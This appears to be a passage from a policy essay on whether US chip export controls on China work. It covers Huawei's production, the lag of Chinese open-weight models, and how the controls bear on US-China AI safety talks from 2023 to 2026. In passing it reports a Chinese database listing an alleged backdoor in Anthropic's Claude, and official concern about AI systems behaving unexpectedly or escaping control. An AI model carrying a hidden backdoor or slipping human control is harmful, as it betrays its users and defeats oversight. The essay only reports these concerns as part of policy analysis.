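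But Huawei has increased production faster than the control advocates' figures implied. In his 2025 interview, McGuire cited a Commerce Department estimate that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips that year and a press report that it would make 600,000 in 2026. Somala and Bye's estimate for 2026 is two and a half times the press report's figure, though they may not be counting the same chips. McGuire's forecast about quality has held up better. He expected no Huawei chip to match the H100 before late 2027, and the Ascend 950 has about half the H100's performance.

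Nvidia has clearly lost business. Huang said in October 2025 that its share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero, and the April 2025 restrictions on its H20 chip led it to take a charge of over $5 billion. Wang is right that American companies have lost money because of the policy. But Huawei's new customers may not give China more computing power. If SMIC's factories limit Huawei's output more than a lack of orders does, extra orders won't lead to many more chips soon. They do bring in money for new factories and tools, which may matter a great deal in ten years. McGuire reported that Chinese toolmakers held only 14 percent of their home market in 2023, but that their share had more than doubled since 2020.

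The Brookings remedy was also partly tested in 2026, when Washington licensed the H200 and Beijing kept most of the chips outside the mainland. American chips can't weaken China's drive for self-reliance if Beijing won't let them in. Years of changing US rules may have taught Beijing not to depend on American suppliers, but if so, lifting the controls now wouldn't do much to reverse that.

### The gap between models

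DeepSeek's R1 is weak evidence that the controls failed. DeepSeek reported training R1's base model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips with slowed interconnects that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. R1 showed that good engineers could do a lot with limited American hardware and that the first chip rule had a serious loophole, but not that Chinese companies could manage without American chips.

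The models of 2026 are better evidence for Wang. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the newer Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the programming tasks that earn American companies their money. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them.

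Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. He took each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out.

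Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with closed models and finds a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. These measures compare open models with closed ones, so they only approximate the gap between China and the United States. They also leave out anything the laboratories haven't released.

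Chinese models are only three months behind, although Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's compute. This is partly because a few well-supplied companies can still assemble enough chips to train a strong model, as the table above shows. Followers also save money by using methods that others have already tested. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Chinese developers have relied on smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models, which they use to train their own. A compute shortage may instead limit how many customers a company can serve or how many experiments it can run at once, and test scores don't measure either.

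### What China would have built without the controls

Even a precise figure for the gap wouldn't settle the argument, because nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls. Suppose the gap is three months. If Chinese companies would have caught up with American ones given free access to Nvidia's chips, the controls have given the United States a three-month lead. But if they would have been about as far behind anyway, with Huawei still a minor supplier because its customers preferred Nvidia, the controls have gained the United States very little and made Huawei a competitor to Nvidia.

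The trend also doesn't clearly favour either side. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, about half R1's lag, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024, and Meta faced no chip controls. Washington also loosened and tightened the rules several times over the same period. Advocates of the controls can blame loopholes for any Chinese success, while critics can credit the pressure to innovate. The new limits on rented compute may provide a better test. It would support McGuire if Chinese models fell well behind over the next couple of years as companies lost access to foreign data centres, but Wang's prediction will look stronger if the gap stays at a few months.

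### Disagreements about facts and about aims

Wang and McGuire disagree about whether China can replace American technology soon enough to make the controls pointless. The hardware estimates for the years up to 2030 favour McGuire, but those for later years are much less certain. McGuire himself cited the head of the Dutch equipment maker ASML, who thought China was 10 to 15 years from building machines as good as ASML's best. Wang gives no date for his long-run forecast, so nothing that happened by 2026 can refute it, but the lack of a date also makes it of little use to an official deciding on a licence next month.

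Their aims are further apart. McGuire wants the United States to stay ahead and to take very little risk of losing its lead. Wang thinks that trying to hold China back is itself dangerous. Controls that worked perfectly would achieve McGuire's aim, but by Wang's reasoning they could make a war more likely. Estimates of Huawei's output cannot settle that disagreement.

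## Do the controls stand in the way of joint AI safety work, as Wang argues?

Wang wants the United States and China to work together on AI safety, and he objects to US pressure on Chinese technology, but in his columns and comments from 2024 to 2026 he never says that the chip controls prevent safety work. Other Chinese scholars do say this. The history of official talks only partly supports them, because the two governments have held or agreed to AI talks several times while the controls were in force.

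### What Wang says about AI safety

Wang wrote his May 2024 column just after the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva. In it he asked the two countries to set international norms and standards for AI, and suggested bilateral agreements on ethics and "safety protocols", but didn't say what the protocols should contain. A year later, his column *In a globalised world, the US and China must build bridges* listed AI among the two countries' "overlapping interests", along with Ukraine, climate change and global health. That column was mostly about tariffs and didn't mention chips.

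Wang came closest to linking the chip controls to joint AI safety work in *From Strategic Rivalry to Strategic Stability*, written after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He called AI "a defining arena of national competition" and gave Trump's changing position on Nvidia sales as his example. He began the next sentence with "But" and wrote that if the two countries can keep discussing guardrails for AI, "strategic stability" will become more than a diplomatic slogan. His wording suggests that the talks can continue despite the dispute over chips, which is nearly the opposite of saying that the dispute blocks them.

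The dangers Wang names are misuse of AI (including by non-state actors), autonomous weapons and the escalation of a crisis. Before the summit he had also written that avoiding an AI arms race should be "at the top of any agenda". American media had reported that the summit would cover three AI topics, which The Wire China lists as unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and non-state actors' misuse of open-source tools. Wang leaves out the first and doesn't mention AI systems that escape human control. Xi Jinping did speak about loss of control that July in Shanghai, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American AI safety institute.

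Wang wants the US and Chinese presidents to discuss AI themselves, with regular channels at lower levels, and he wants both countries to do more through the United Nations. China has been building another forum. Trivium China's *China proposes World AI Cooperation Organization at WAIC* (2025) covers Premier Li Qiang's proposal for a body based in Shanghai, and People's Daily Online's *Beyond competition* (2026) reports its creation a year later. Neither of Wang's comments from May 2026 mentions the organization.

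International bodies probably can't do AI safety work alone. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) expected China's influence in these bodies to grow as the Trump administration dismissed global AI governance. But he thought the bodies might come to matter less, and concluded that the United States and China would have to deal with the hard problems directly.

### The case that the controls do block safety work

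Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that export controls and talk of "winning the AI race" are crowding out cooperation on shared dangers. Wang does not make this link. A May 2024 commentary in China Daily put "small yards with high fences" first among the obstacles to joint AI governance. Outside China, the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also blames the aggressive US approach for upending progress towards a global safety framework.

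Wang's argument, spelled out, is that Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back and therefore distrusts American safety proposals, since a limit on dangerous AI could be one more way to keep China behind. On this argument, each country's companies and researchers also lose access to the other's chips, models and people, so neither side knows much about what the other is building. Governments in that position will struggle to agree on limits and to check that the other side is keeping them.

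Beijing certainly sees the controls as an obstacle to joint AI safety work, and Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead gave it good reason to. It is harder to say whether they caused the present level of distrust. In a September 2026 article that Tsinghua CISS republished, Xiao described a run of hostile moves over AI models. US officials had considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, and a Chinese government database had listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned the model internally. She warned that such moves could undermine the dialogue both governments had agreed to restart. But these quarrels are about spying and sabotage, and the two countries would probably have them even if Nvidia could sell freely in China.

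The loss of contact is only partial. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS. The talks began three years before the first chip rules and continued after them. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes joint research on AI governance growing even as official cooperation broke down. American researchers can also download and test China's open-weight models, regardless of the chip rules.

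ICAS, a Washington think tank, warns that in the longer term, more restrictions could push China to build a self-sufficient AI industry and make it harder for the two countries to manage AI together. That seems plausible. If Chinese laboratories used only Chinese chips and software, American officials would know less about them and have fewer suppliers to ask.

### Official talks, 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration tightened the chip rules in October 2023, but this evidently didn't deter Xi from agreeing with Biden to start the government dialogue on AI when they met near San Francisco about four weeks later. Fudan University traces the dialogue's origins to that summit.

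When US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, Beijing appeared to have complained about the controls, while the Americans raised China's possible misuse of AI, according to The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024). Xu and Sun's *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (2024) says the two sides agreed to discuss their concerns and explain how each handled AI risks at home, especially the risks of advanced systems. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks.

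The choice of delegates may have been part of the problem. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting "a mismatch". According to Wang's column, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led one side, and two American officials who specialised in technology, Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, led the other. A diplomat responsible for the whole relationship would naturally bring up its biggest grievances, while technology specialists would want to talk about technology. Lifting the controls would have removed one grievance without putting Chinese AI experts in charge of the delegation.

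The one substantive result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings, neither government had to extract a concession from the other. Each thought the restraint was wise for its own reasons, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Such an understanding is easy to reach, which helps explain why it was possible in a year when Beijing had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control over US weapons sales to Taiwan. Two weeks later, Washington added its controls on memory and chipmaking equipment. Beijing retaliated by banning exports of gallium and other minerals to the United States, but it didn't renounce the nuclear understanding.

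Official AI talks then lapsed throughout 2025, even though Trump relaxed the chip controls, first for the H20 in July and then for the H200 in December. This suggests that the controls were not the main obstacle. The administration's general attitude to AI governance is a better explanation. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told agencies to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and in September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council.

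ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that Anthropic's Mythos model, which is very good at finding ways into computer systems, "spooked officials" in Washington into opening a dialogue with China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar reason at the Beijing summit, where Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes him as saying that the two countries would work on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

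Trump and Xi agreed at the summit to set up a new government dialogue, without settling the chip dispute. The agreement ended a two-year freeze, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Fudan University reports that the US trade representative told Bloomberg TV that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion".

The agreement was thin, though. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reports that nobody signed anything and that Trump, asked which guardrails he meant, answered "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". China announced the dialogue first, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* observed that the United States had issued no similar statement. The staffing was again an odd fit. Brookings' *Can the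 US and China cooperate on AI?* reports that Trump had put Bessent's Treasury team in charge of preparing the trip.

Pekingnology reported that the two governments planned to hold their first meeting in mid-September 2026. It is unclear whether they met as planned or agreed on anything. Washington's rule on remote access to chips and Beijing's angry reply came two months later, the kind of escalation Xiao had warned about.

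So the controls haven't stopped the governments from talking, but they may have made the talks worse. The United States and China held no official AI dialogue before October 2022, so there are no earlier talks to compare these with. Even scholars who dislike the controls don't treat them as a complete barrier. Xiao, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, says that treating AI as a security contest complicates cooperation but makes dialogue on military AI more urgent. Her Tsinghua colleague Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, says the two countries made some constructive progress even as their technological competition intensified.

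### Does an American lead buy time for caution?

Some supporters of the controls think they make AI safer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued this in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He doesn't think anyone can stop the development of powerful AI, but he thinks democracies can slow it a little. If they deny chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies, he argues, they gain a few years to build AI more carefully without falling behind.

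A rough calculation shows how long such a buffer might last. Suppose American companies are three months ahead, about the gap that Raschka measured. If they cut their pace by half and Chinese companies kept theirs, Chinese companies would catch up in six months. If the controls also slowed Chinese companies to three-quarters of their current pace, catching up would take twelve months. It could take longer, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. Amodei's argument therefore depends less on today's small gap in models than on whether a shortage of compute will slow China down later.

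This argument also depends on American companies using the extra time for safety work. They compete with each other as well as with China, and a lead over DeepSeek gives Google no reason to wait for OpenAI. Amodei recognises this and wants common rules for companies within democracies. Without such rules, the lead may only benefit whichever company moves fastest. His own company would also gain from weaker Chinese competition, although that doesn't make his reasoning wrong.

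Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that the controls will buy much time, arguing that smuggling has undermined them and that AI progress now depends less on hardware. The evidence on Huawei's output suggests that the paper underestimates the controls' effect on total compute, but the small gap between US and Chinese models supports its view.

Babic and Wong (2026) object to the idea of a race. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other, and if one swerves, the other does best to keep going. They say AI is different because one country can use a model without taking it away from the other. They prefer to compare it to the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each settles for a hare if he doubts that the other will cooperate. On that view, the two countries mainly need to trust each other, and the controls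 make that harder. The comparison works well for preventing accidents and terrorist misuse, where both countries gain from the same precautions, but badly for weapons, because a better military AI is valuable to one side precisely when the other doesn't have it.

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive and author, rejects the belief that China would race ahead if the United States slowed down, calling it "complete BS" in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He may be right, but neither government has slowed down to test it. Wang Huiyao doesn't answer the argument about buying time. His call to avoid an AI arms race implies that he would reject it, since Amodei's plan is to win the race by enough to be able to relax.

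### Can Washington trade the controls for safety commitments?

Another defence of the controls is that they give Washington leverage over Beijing. The United States could offer better chips or equipment in return for safety commitments that it can check, and could tighten the rules again if China broke them. It would lose this leverage if it lifted the controls first.

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that this kind of pressure works only when the target depends on the other side much more than the other side depends on it, and when the demand is small enough for the target to accept. According to the essay, US measures against China over the past decade have met neither condition. Several large American chipmakers, including Intel and Qualcomm, were earning more in China than at home, so the pressure hurt them as well.

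China has since shown that it can apply pressure of its own. Bresnick (2026) writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that China's rare earth controls "spooked" Washington into seeking a technological détente. Beijing has also kept most H200s out of the mainland, so it is unlikely to trade safety commitments for more of them. Chipmaking equipment would be a far better offer, because China can't replace the best foreign machines until 2030 or later. For the same reason, supporters of the controls would be least willing to give it up. When Washington relaxed the rules on the H200, it asked for a quarter of the revenue but nothing on AI safety.

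Wang's answer is that "cooperation cannot be coerced", a remark he made about trade in April 2025. Taken literally, this is false, as Beijing's success with rare earths shows, but it is a reasonable warning about safety agreements. A government that signs one only to get chips has little reason to keep to it once the chips arrive, and outsiders may find it very hard to see what happens inside an AI laboratory.

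### Keeping safety talks apart from the chip dispute

The nuclear understanding suggests a simpler approach, in which each government takes precautions it wants anyway and tells the other about them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel" and recommends modest goals, since the two rivals won't coordinate every step. The two countries already agree on enough to begin. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 policy and company documents from both countries and found shared concerns about the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms.

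Brookings recommends the nuclear understanding as a possible model for the new dialogue, but it lists the dialogue's relationship to the chip controls among the issues officials need to address to put the talks on the right path, along with who attends, how to treat open-source models and whether China gets access to American ones. Settling the chip question early would help both sides. Beijing would know whether safety talks could ever lead to looser controls, and Washington could keep a meeting about terrorists and AI from turning into a negotiation over Nvidia's chips.

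Wang's own proposals would allow the two governments to discuss AI safety separately from chip controls. The trade and investment boards he proposes would handle commercial disputes, and he treats AI risks as a matter for the presidents and regular security channels. He has never made looser chip controls a condition for safety talks.

Keeping AI safety work separate from the chip dispute gets harder as the goals become more ambitious. Two governments can warn each other about a terrorist plot, or keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, without discussing semiconductors. But the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to use the September dialogue to consider pacing the development of the most advanced AI. An agreement to do that would probably have to limit large training runs, and inspectors would need to know where the chips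 were. Companies that had smuggled their chips, or rented them through intermediaries, would have strong reason to hide them. Beijing would also ask whether a common limit was meant to keep China in second place. Xiao's objection to the controls is serious for an agreement of this kind.
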